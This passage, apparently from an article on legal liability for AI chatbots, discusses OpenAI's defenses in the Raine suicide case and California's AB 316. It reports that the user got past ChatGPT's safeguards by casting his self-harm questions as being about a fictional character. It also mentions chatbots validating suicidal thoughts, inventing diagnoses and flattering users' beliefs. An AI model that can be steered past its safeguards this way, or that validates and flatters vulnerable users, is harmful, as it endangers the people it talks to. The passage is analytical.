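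Companies also argue that users are responsible for their own actions. In the Raine case, AI Standard of Care reports, OpenAI says that Adam had thought about suicide for years, got around safeguards by pretending his questions were about a fictional character, and broke terms of use that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. Evidence of earlier suicidal thoughts can weaken the claim that a chatbot's validation caused a death, because the user brought those thoughts to the conversation. It is less effective against a claim that a false statement caused harm, because a person who was already suicidal when they asked for a helpline still needed the right number.

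OpenAI also invokes Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. That defense fits poorly when a chatbot invents a diagnosis, since no other person supplied it. It might be stronger where a chatbot mostly repeated a user's own belief, although the praise and arguments the chatbot added would still be its own. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing, as Air Canada tried to, that the system caused the harm autonomously.
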